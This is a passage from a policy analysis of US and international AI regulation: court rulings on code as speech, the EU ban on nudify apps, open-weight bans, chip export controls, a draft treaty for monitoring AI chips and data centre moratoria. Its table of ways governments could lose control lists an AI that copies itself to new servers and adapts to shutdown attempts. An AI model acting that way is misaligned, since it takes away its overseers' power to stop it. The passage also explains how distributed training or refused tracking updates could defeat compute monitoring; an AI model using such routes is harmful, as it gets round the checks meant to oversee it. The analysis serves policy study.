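*In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from the gun control group Everytown Law, presents the ruling as a clear victory for regulation. *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), from the Second Amendment Foundation, which challenged the law alongside the company, says the case was decided mostly on technicalities. The challengers describe the decision more accurately, since the court never asked whether New Jersey's law would survive if the files did count as speech. But the ruling makes such laws easier to defend, because challengers must now show that their code expresses something.

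The Supreme Court may take the case. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree, and asks whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only with further signs of expression. New Jersey at first chose not to respond. The Court asked for a response in September, which suggests that at least one justice was interested, and the state filed its opposition on November 25 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

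Krause also rejected the claim that New Jersey's law was too vague, because a jury can decide as a question of fact whether a file can program a printer to make a gun. But in August a Texas judge found that a federal rule requiring serial numbers and background checks for gun kits and parts was too vague and violated the right to bear arms, according to The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026). That case concerned physical objects rather than files, and nobody has a constitutional right to AI comparable to the right to bear arms. The vagueness rulings still matter for the Sanders–Casar bill. A ban on publishing the weights of models above a stated training compute would resemble New Jersey's law, while the bill's precursor clause would give a jury much less basis for a decision.

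Some states are now trying to control 3D printers instead. Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts* reports that California, Colorado, New York and Washington are moving to restrict them, and that some manufacturers use AI to detect gun designs. A printer is easier to regulate than a file because somebody has to build and sell it. But many hobbyists build their own printers, and detection software may also block harmless parts that look like guns.

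### AI tools that make fake nude images

The newest software bans cover AI tools that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude or sexual image without their consent. Apps that can do this have been downloaded hundreds of millions of times, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

American federal law on AI-generated intimate images mostly targets the images rather than the software that makes them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or made by AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law can reduce the harm from a posted image, but it does not stop anyone from making one.

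The European Union's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes also covers the tools that make them. Since December 2, 2026, nobody may sell or operate an AI system in the EU that is designed to make these images or child sexual abuse material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards against making them. A general image generator can stay on the market if its safeguards are adequate. Deliberately using AI to make such material is also illegal. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority says in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) that the rules concern a system's purpose and use, not the technology itself.

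On the first day of the ban, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep these apps off their services and how they stop users, including children, from downloading illegal ones. This is a sensible place to start because a tool that nobody can find in an app store or search engine will lose many of its users, even if European courts can't reach its owner.

Nobody yet has good evidence of how many companies have complied. The Commission's questions show only that it has started to enforce the ban, and its guidelines on what the ban covers are still a draft, open for comment until January 8, 2027. Researchers could learn more by counting the tools available in European app stores before and after December 2, and by comparing traffic to the main websites from inside and outside the EU. A fall in app listings alone could mislead if users had moved to websites or private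 chat groups.

Enforcement is also in doubt, because many national authorities may lack the legal powers they need, according to an analysis that Attack of the Fanboy cites. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to make these images harder to create and to push large companies to improve their safeguards. That seems realistic, but the ban will have less effect on someone who downloads an open-weight image model, trains it further on explicit pictures and runs it on a home computer. The EU's AI law also generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law may have to cover much of this private use.

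Even so, the ban could help a lot of people. A teenager who would use a free app to humiliate a classmate may not bother to install and configure an image model. When each use harms one or a few victims, a law that prevents half the uses does roughly half the good of a perfect one.

### What this means for published AI models

A partial ban protects less against AI that could cause a catastrophe, because one determined user might be enough to cause it. A ban that stopped only casual users would do little about a group that wanted to make a biological weapon and had someone who could run a model privately.

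The best time to restrict a model is before its weights leave the developer. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Someone leaked them online about a week later, and Meta could not get them back. A law can require stronger security for unpublished weights and forbid a company to publish them. Once thousands of people have copies, a ban on possession would let authorities prosecute those they caught, but other copies would remain.

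No ban can therefore stop a determined user from getting AI as capable as the best open-weight model already published. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If that is right and every developer in the world stopped today, people would still have AI about as capable as the best closed models of four months ago.

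Open models keep improving while legislators debate a ban. If a ban took a year to pass, and open models kept improving without falling further behind closed ones, the public would by then have open models better than today's best closed ones. People can also improve a published model by training it further.

Four months is an estimate of the average gap, and the gap for a particular ability could be much longer or shorter. Test scores can make the gap look shorter than it is, because a developer may train a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at unfamiliar work. Companies also use some of their best models internally before releasing them, so if the comparison covers only released models, it misses part of their lead.

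Supporters of a ban reply that copying a model doesn't create a better one. The 400-billion-weight model described earlier fills about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so someone with a fast home connection could download it in under two hours. Training it would take thousands of chips for months, along with engineers who know how to keep such a run going. Those chips and engineers are scarce, so a ban on training could keep more capable models from becoming available, though it could not remove the ones already in circulation. Scarcity of this kind did not help the export rules on encryption, because Zimmermann wrote PGP on an ordinary computer.

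This reply is strong as long as frontier training needs a large data centre, but it weakens as better methods and distillation reduce the computation required. It also depends on what developers in other countries publish, because Americans could download a foreign model as easily as a domestic one.

Running a large model is also harder than storing it. The 800 gigabytes would fill the memory of ten chips that hold 80 gigabytes each. Compressing each weight to half a byte would reduce that to three chips, usually with some loss of quality. The need for this many chips would therefore stop many hobbyists from running the largest models, but not a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group.

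A ban on use could still work well against ordinary businesses. A hospital or bank would not build its services on an illegal model, and a cloud company would not knowingly host one, for much the same reasons that software companies obeyed the encryption rules. Developers would then find it harder to earn money from banned models, so they would have less reason to train and publish new ones, though a government or wealthy donor could still pay for them.

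### Whether the First Amendment allows such a ban

A US court would probably treat a ban on training a model differently from a ban on publishing one. The rulings above dealt with ordinary code and gun files, so the court would have to reason by analogy.

The government could argue that training is conduct rather than speech. Training a model means running an enormous number of calculations on physical machines, and a limit on those calculations applies whatever the model is for. The government could also compare a model to a car engine, as Krause did with purely functional code. It could add that weights are much closer to object code than to source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and understand the ideas in them.

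A developer would argue that a language model exists to produce words, so a ban on training one resembles a restriction on printing presses. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it fell on newspapers, although paper and ink are not speech. People also have some right to receive information, whether or not the source has rights. But courts have not readily accepted that a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

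The developer has a better case on publication. Scientists publish weights so that others can check their results, look for hidden flaws and build on the work. This is much like the peer review that persuaded Fletcher to protect encryption code. But the same file can be both a scientific publication and working software. Under Krause's test, a university that released a model with a paper explaining it might get more protection than a company that released one without explanation, even if both models were equally dangerous.

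If the First Amendment applied, the result would depend on how strictly the court examined the law. A law aimed at what a model does would probably face intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the law serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied this standard to the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court upheld the law unanimously and gave considerable weight to Congress's judgement about national security. A law aimed at the opinions in a model's output would face a much stricter test and would probably fail.

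A ban on training above a compute threshold would therefore have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. A ban on publishing weights is harder to predict. A ban on papers about training methods would be the hardest to defend, because a paper is plainly speech. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

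The approval system in the Sanders–Casar bill could face the problems Fletcher identified, because it would be a prior restraint if releasing a model counted as speech. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the new department clear standards and a short deadline, and by letting companies appeal quickly to a court. The bill's temporary pause would be more vulnerable to challenge, since it would block new releases with no fixed end date.

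If the government had to show in court that a ban would directly reduce a real danger, a developer could point out that anyone can already download an equally capable model. That would be a good defence for publishing a model no more capable than those already public, but not for publishing one far more capable, because a ban could still keep a new ability out of circulation.

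## Can a law limit AI through its chips?

A law could probably limit the largest AI training runs through their chips, because a few companies make the chips and each run needs thousands of them. Smaller runs are much harder to stop, and they matter more each year as developers learn to do more with less computation. American export controls show that a limit on chips depends on the government that enforces it. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers, close to the highest estimate of the total number ever smuggled into the country.

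### Why chips are the usual target

AI developers need data, training methods, skilled people and chips. Data and methods are easy to copy, and people can move to another country. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that officials can count, and because a stolen chip design is of little use without one of the most complicated factories in the world.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that very few firms work at each stage of AI chip production. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and perhaps only two or three of its plants can make most AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly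 all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and its competitors include AMD, Google and Huawei. Companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo build the chips into servers. China is developing its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, draws 700 watts. A hundred thousand of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can photograph the substations and transmission lines that supply it. Scher and his co-authors think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s.

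### A draft agreement to control them

Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and run its executive council, and a technical body would oversee the work. Each member country would need its own laws to bind its companies. Congress passed such a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms.

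The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval. The developer would have to show officials its code and training data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

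The ban would start well below the amount of computation companies already use to train models. The paper counts between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. It proposes a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and because training methods would probably improve before the agreement took effect. Officials could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

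To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters would have to move them into monitored buildings and use them remotely.

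The table shows why Scher and colleagues chose 16, and when they expect governments to have registered clusters of each size.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

These times are based on each chip performing nearly 10^15 operations per second. That is about two and a half times the rate used earlier because it is the rate for faster, less precise arithmetic.

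The timetable is optimistic for small clusters. Governments would look for them using sales records, inspections, interviews with technicians, undercover operations and whistleblowers, but the proposal concedes that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Its draft text gives governments 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster, but its timetable allows two years for the smallest.

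Under the agreement, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole executive council. A country with its own factory could leave the agreement and keep producing chips, whereas chips it had bought would be useful for only a few years.

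Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one, so slow cables could limit a data centre to running finished models. Inspectors could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and rerun some of the work the owner declared. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Permanent inspectors are already normal in some American industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear plant, and meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present.

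The agreement would restrict research too, because better methods would let the same chips produce more capable AI. The restrictions would cover work on more efficient general-purpose training, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. By the paper's estimate, the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow many of them.

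The weakest part of the draft is its rule for inspecting suspected secret sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the executive council agreed by consensus. The council would begin with two members, China and the United States, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on each country's intelligence agencies, and on asylum for whistleblowers, to expose cheating that the council did not investigate. Members could respond with sanctions and, in extreme cases, disrupt the prohibited work themselves.

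### How governments could lose the option

Any such agreement depends on conditions that may not last. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) sets out 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Barnett is one of Scher's three co-authors and is not Matthew Barnett, the critic of an indefinite pause. The table lists each way and his judgement of whether governments could reverse it.

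| Route | What would go wrong | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Smuggling, stockpiling and secret military sites leave too many chips unaccounted for | With difficulty |
| Governments lose track of new chips | Chip factories spread to more countries, or someone finds a simpler way to make chips | With difficulty |
| Owners defeat the monitoring | Rivals stop trusting it and demand that chips be switched off | Yes |
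| Distributed training | Developers link small, unmonitored clusters into one large run | With difficulty |
| Better training methods | A dangerous model needs less and less computation | Almost impossible |
| New kinds of AI, or longer running times | Training compute no longer indicates what a system can do | Almost impossible |
| Research limits fail | Researchers move to uncooperative countries or work in secret state programmes | With difficulty |
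| A developer trains a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that all the copies are gone | Almost impossible |
| A dangerous model is published or stolen | People can run it on a few unmonitored chips | Almost impossible |
| An AI spreads by itself | It copies itself to new servers and adapts to attempts to shut it down | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI | Businesses and voters oppose restrictions | With difficulty |
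| AI companies gain influence | They lobby against limits and may use AI to persuade the public | Yes |
| States refuse inspections | Rivals cannot be sure that others are complying | Yes |
| States expect no punishment | They cheat | Yes |
| World politics changes | The United States and China go to war, or more countries can build advanced AI | With difficulty |

All five routes he considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or software. A government can buy back or seize chips, but it can't make people forget a better training method. Tracking chips would therefore preserve the option to restrain AI only while dangerous models remained expensive to train.

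Barnett concludes that governments would have to stop a dangerous model before anyone trained it, because it would be hard to control afterward. He estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it may take only a few. The computation needed for a given ability also falls each year, by a factor that published estimates put between 3 and 60. The weights of the largest open models fill about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Normal training also leaves copies of the model on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

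He defines "dangerous" broadly enough to include a model that could substantially help build a more dangerous one. Scher and his co-authors judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of this. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has since sped up, mostly because AI is helping with research, so that judgement now looks out of date. If current models qualify as dangerous, governments would have to monitor what people do with finished models, which both papers describe as much harder than monitoring training.

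Barnett recommends five kinds of preparation:

- Governments should find existing chips, crack down on smuggling and require new chips to prove their location in order to work. They should also encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- They should keep chipmaking equipment in countries likely to accept inspections later.
- They should pay for research on monitoring that can withstand attacks by another state.
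- They should require developers to report their models' abilities, safety incidents and stocks of chips.
- The United States and China should start sharing information, such as the locations of major data centres.

The reporting and research would cost little compared with a pause, and would be useful even if a government never imposed one. The title's claim that the window is closing is harder to test. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so his argument supports acting early but doesn't show how long Congress has to act.

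### Training across distant sites

Distributed training could let developers get around a limit on cluster size. In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections to the model over very fast cables after every step. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes over the internet.

Suppose ten sites have 16 H100s each and train a model with 50 billion weights, processing a million tokens per site in each step. At the speeds in the first table, a step takes about 19 seconds. Sending 100 gigabytes of changes over a one-gigabit connection takes about 13 minutes, so sites that sent changes after every step would spend nearly all their time waiting. If they sent them every 500 steps, they would wait 13 minutes after more than two and a half hours of work. The ten sites could perform 10^24 operations in about 11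 weeks with chips worth $5 million, though training at separate sites may produce a somewhat worse model.

The draft agreement makes this illegal because it treats chips that work together as one cluster. But each site would look like a lawful cluster that nobody had to declare, and inspectors would have to discover that the sites were connected.

Small groups have already trained models this way. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. The training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, which is above the level at which the agreement would require approval but far below the level it would ban. Barnett cites further research from 2026 by both frontier companies and smaller groups, including a study that found one such method works reliably as models grow. This work makes a limit based on the size of each site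 less secure, though it doesn't prove that ten hidden sites could train a model that matches a leading one.

Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so 16 H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes between them, can train a model of up to about 80 billion weights. Halving the permitted memory would roughly halve the maximum model size, unless developers found a way to split the model between sites. Governments could also lower the 16-chip limit, but they would then have to inspect many more people. Or they could ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic, though a skilled group might disguise it.

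### What export controls show about enforcement

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The executive branch made these rules under powers that Congress delegated, and they are meant to hold back China rather than AI in general. But they are the best available test of whether officials can control where chips go.

Scher and his co-authors think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally, though they do not explain how they got this range. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such wide ranges mean nobody has a reliable count. Even the lower figures are a problem for an agreement with a low training limit. If investigators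 recovered 99 percent of 100,000 smuggled chips, someone who brought the remaining 1,000 together could perform 10^24 operations in 12 days.

The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, suggests that enforcement can be slow even when officials know whom to investigate. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, report that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, until November 23, 2026.

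By then the administration had also relaxed the rules. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 11 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November. At Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate, smugglers would need about six years to move that many. Tencent had approval for 150,000 of the chips and Alibaba for 75,000. Lau and colleagues note that the Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies.

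None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China, so the approvals had less effect than one would expect from the total. But they show that an administration can lift a limit by granting licences, without asking Congress to change the law.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy restricted chips may be able to rent them in another country. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop this. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce rule.

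Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to send covered chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. The rule adds up the computing power of data centres that share work, and it can cover chips that are already installed if the owner starts renting them to a company based in one of those countries.

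The rule requires a licence rather than imposing a complete ban. Officials will consider applications case by case, and data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because buyers there might pass them on. There is an exception for companies with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

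The limit would stop a Chinese company from openly renting a huge foreign data centre, but it would still allow substantial training. With 750 H100s, a company could reach 10^24 operations in about 16 days and 10^25 in just over five months. It could also rent a few hundred chips from each of several providers and train across them. The rule would probably count those data centres as linked, but each provider might not know about the other rentals.

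According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also repealed a never-enforced Biden administration regulation that would have controlled exports of some model weights. American controls now apply mainly to the chips used to train a model and do little to stop the export of a finished one.

### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress may soon write stricter controls into law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3, 2026, to include three chip bills in the annual defence policy bill. Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve their inclusion. Congress has passed a defence policy bill every year for half a century, but as of December 4 it had not yet passed this one, and negotiators had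 not released the final text.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require that exported AI chips have location tracking or some other way to monitor the inventory.
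- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools by companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, then impose the controls on foreign companies themselves.

The bills have changed during negotiations. The House version of the defence bill had no comparable provisions, and the AI Overwatch Act began as a plan to give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). An outright ban gives Congress more control, because blocking each licence would require a new law, which the president could veto. Negotiators also softened the Match Act so that companies could still repair restricted machines in China with American permission.

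Nvidia's position has weakened since 2025, when, with White House support, it helped remove a milder measure from the defence bill. Huang resigned in November 2026 during a scandal over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members, and this increased support in both parties for the restrictions. Beijing had already denounced the three bills in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

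Of the three, the Chip Security Act would do the most to prepare for a wider limit on AI, because it could let officials locate exported chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be possible. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own software to track chips for US government audits. This suggests that tracking cooperative customers is practical, but the software might not work against an owner who wanted to defeat it. Scher and his co-authors also warn that owners of existing chips could refuse to install tracking updates.

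### Objections and replies

A government that can monitor every large group of chips could also learn a lot about lawful work, including medical research and private business. Scher and his co-authors accept that officials could misuse this power. They would reduce the risk by defining the inspectors' authority narrowly, keeping the 16-chip limit above what almost any individual owns, and using less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely. For others, the safeguards have to be good enough by themselves, but the draft leaves most of the monitoring details to be settled later.

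The limits on research are harder to defend in a free country. The authors say they dislike them too but see no alternative. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, work that takes 10^24 operations today would fit under the unmonitored limit of 10^22 in just over four years. Home computers would eventually become dangerously powerful, and the authors think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. They add that a single invention can save years of work. One study credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with reducing the computation needed about sevenfold.

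For these reasons, a long halt would need limits on research, but a ban on publishing papers would face serious First Amendment objections in the United States. Congress could more easily restrict the largest experiments or refuse to fund such research. Either would leave private researchers free to develop better methods on a small scale.

Another objection is that governments need not look for chips already sold, because new ones will soon outnumber them. According to the paper, however, the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden, however small their share of the total. This is a strong reply, because a thousand hidden chips can do as much training in a world with 100 million chips as in a world with 1 million, and better methods would make them more useful each year. Voluntary registration would not solve the problem, since the United States and China would each suspect the other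 of hiding some chips.

Some critics might instead think the agreement too weak, because a country that left it could quickly restart training with the chips it still had. Destroying the chips and the factories would delay such a country by perhaps a decade, but the agreement would keep them so that people can go on using existing AI. A country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters before leaving. Still, the paper acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

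### What would settle whether chip control is feasible

Congress could order an audit to find out how well officials can track chips. Auditors would pick chips at random from the manufacturers' sales records and try to find each one. The share they failed to find would matter less than the total number of missing chips it implied and their last known locations. Ten thousand missing chips scattered among small companies would be much less worrying than 1,000 that had all gone to the same reseller.

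Monitoring needs a harder test, in which a skilled team could try to train a model inside a monitored data centre while pretending to run an existing one. The inspectors would use only the tools a law would allow them. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could be monitored remotely even if a capable state tried to defeat the monitoring. Until then, a limit would depend on on-site inspectors, so the test should also measure how many each data centre needs.

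Researchers could also train the same model on one large cluster and on many small, distant ones, and measure how much worse the small clusters do. If ten sites with 16 chips each did nearly as well as a single cluster of 160, a 16-chip limit would be too high. If the results became much worse as the sites got smaller, governments could leave small clusters alone and concentrate on the big ones.

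None of these tests requires an agreement with China. American data centres hold most of the world's AI chips, so Congress could require their owners to register them now. It could also limit how the owners use them, though developers might then look for chips in other countries.

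## What moratoria on data centres do to AI development

Moratoria on data centres have stopped or delayed much construction in the United States, but nobody has yet shown that they have slowed AI development. AI companies can keep training models in their existing data centres, and developers turned away by one town can often build in another. Most of the states and towns that have acted did so because of electricity bills, water use and noise, and their rules apply to data centres whether or not they are used for AI. S. 4214, the federal bill that Senator Sanders introduced in March 2026, targets AI itself and would be harder to get around, but it would also let existing data centres keep running.

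### What S. 4214 would stop

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a site counts as an AI data centre if it develops or operates AI models "at scale", whatever its size. A site with more than 20 megawatts of capacity also counts if it can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or if it cools its hardware with liquid. Connected sites under common control count as one, so a company could not get under the 20-megawatt threshold by dividing a campus into 19-megawatt buildings.

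Inspectors could apply the equipment test by checking wiring and pipes. Racks in older data centres typically draw less than 10 kilowatts, while a single server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can draw about 10, so two in one rack would reach the limit. But the test also covers computers that have little to do with commercial AI. The bill does not exempt hospitals, universities or the government. On its face, it would bar upgrades to El Capitan, a liquid-cooled supercomputer at the Livermore laboratory that draws about 30 megawatts and mainly simulates nuclear weapons.

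The use test is vaguer, because the bill does not define "at scale". But the sponsors needed something like it, because a 20-megawatt site can do a lot of training. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 20 megawatts would power about 14,000 of them. At the speed assumed earlier for chips of that generation, they could perform 10^25 operations, the Sanders–Casar threshold, in about 20 days.

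No construction or upgrade could "commence or proceed" once the bill became law, so work on half-finished sites would stop too. Without the ban on upgrades, a company could increase its computing power by replacing the chips in an old building, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. The bill does not define "upgrading", so owners and officials could disagree about whether a company may replace a broken server with a faster one.

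To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the industry's gains with workers, and protect people near new data centres. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Some conditions are very demanding. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, and affected communities could reject them. The conditions would not bind a later Congress, so they work best as a bargaining position, giving companies that want to build data centres a reason to stop opposing AI legislation.

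The bill sets no fines or prison terms for illegal construction. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The secretary would also publish quarterly reports on each data centre's energy, water, noise, jobs and finances. The reports would be useful even without a moratorium, because much of this information is now private.

The last part of the bill is meant to stop the industry from moving abroad. The Commerce Department would have to ban exports to any country without laws comparable to those the bill requires in the United States. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale. Probably no country has all of the required laws, so the ban would at first cover nearly the whole world, including American allies. Because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's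 chips in Taiwan, the department would have to apply the ban to goods that never enter the United States, as it already does with some chips bound for China.

The export ban and the halt on building and upgrades would together leave new American AI chips with few legal buyers. Until foreign chipmakers could supply substitutes, the export ban might slow AI worldwide more than the halt in American construction would.

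### What existing data centres could still do

S. 4214 would let companies keep using the data centres they had when it passed. A 100-megawatt site could power about 70,000 H100s, which could perform about 9 × 10^26 operations in a year. That is 90 times the Sanders–Casar threshold, and the largest companies have several times as much power as such a site. A company could also move chips from serving customers to training. Raising the share of its chips used for training from a fifth to three-fifths would triple its training compute without building anything.

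Better methods would also keep increasing what the same chips could do. Suppose that each year a company's computing power grew fourfold and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third. Together these would produce a twelvefold gain each year, or about 3.6 doublings. If the company's computing power stopped growing, the threefold gain from methods would remain, or about 1.6 doublings, so progress would continue at a little under half its former pace. These rates are assumptions, and a halt might also slow the search for better methods, because researchers need chips for their experiments.

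A construction halt therefore slows AI development rather than stopping it, and the effect is delayed. A data centre that a town rejects in 2026 might not have opened until 2028, so models released next year will mostly come from sites that developers have already built or nearly finished.

Like the other AI bills, S. 4214 will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union found at least 47 congressional candidates who won in November and had supported a federal data centre moratorium. Sponsors of a new bill would start with a sizeable group of supporters but would need many more votes to pass it.

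### What states have done

New York's legislature approved a one-year moratorium on data centres on June 4, 2026 (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). Governor Kathy Hochul neither signed nor vetoed it. On July 14 she issued an executive order that suspends, for up to a year, state environmental permits for data centres that need more than 50 megawatts. The moratorium in force is therefore an executive measure, which a governor can withdraw without the legislature's approval.

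The bill would go further than Hochul's order. It would apply to data centres of 20 megawatts or more (WXXI News, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). It would exempt only public research, while the order also exempts hospitals and educational facilities. The bill also contains permanent rules, including special electricity and water rates for data centres and a requirement that they use 90 percent renewable energy by 2040 (BTPM, *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation*, 2026). The governor has already paused the largest projects, so her signature would matter most for these permanent rules. On December 2 the bill was on its way to her desk (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026), and she has until the end of the year to decide.

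New York gave up less by pausing construction of big data centres for a year than a state that attracts more of them would have. AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that the state had not attracted the largest sites. The order probably affects one very large project, a 500-megawatt data centre in Genesee County. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

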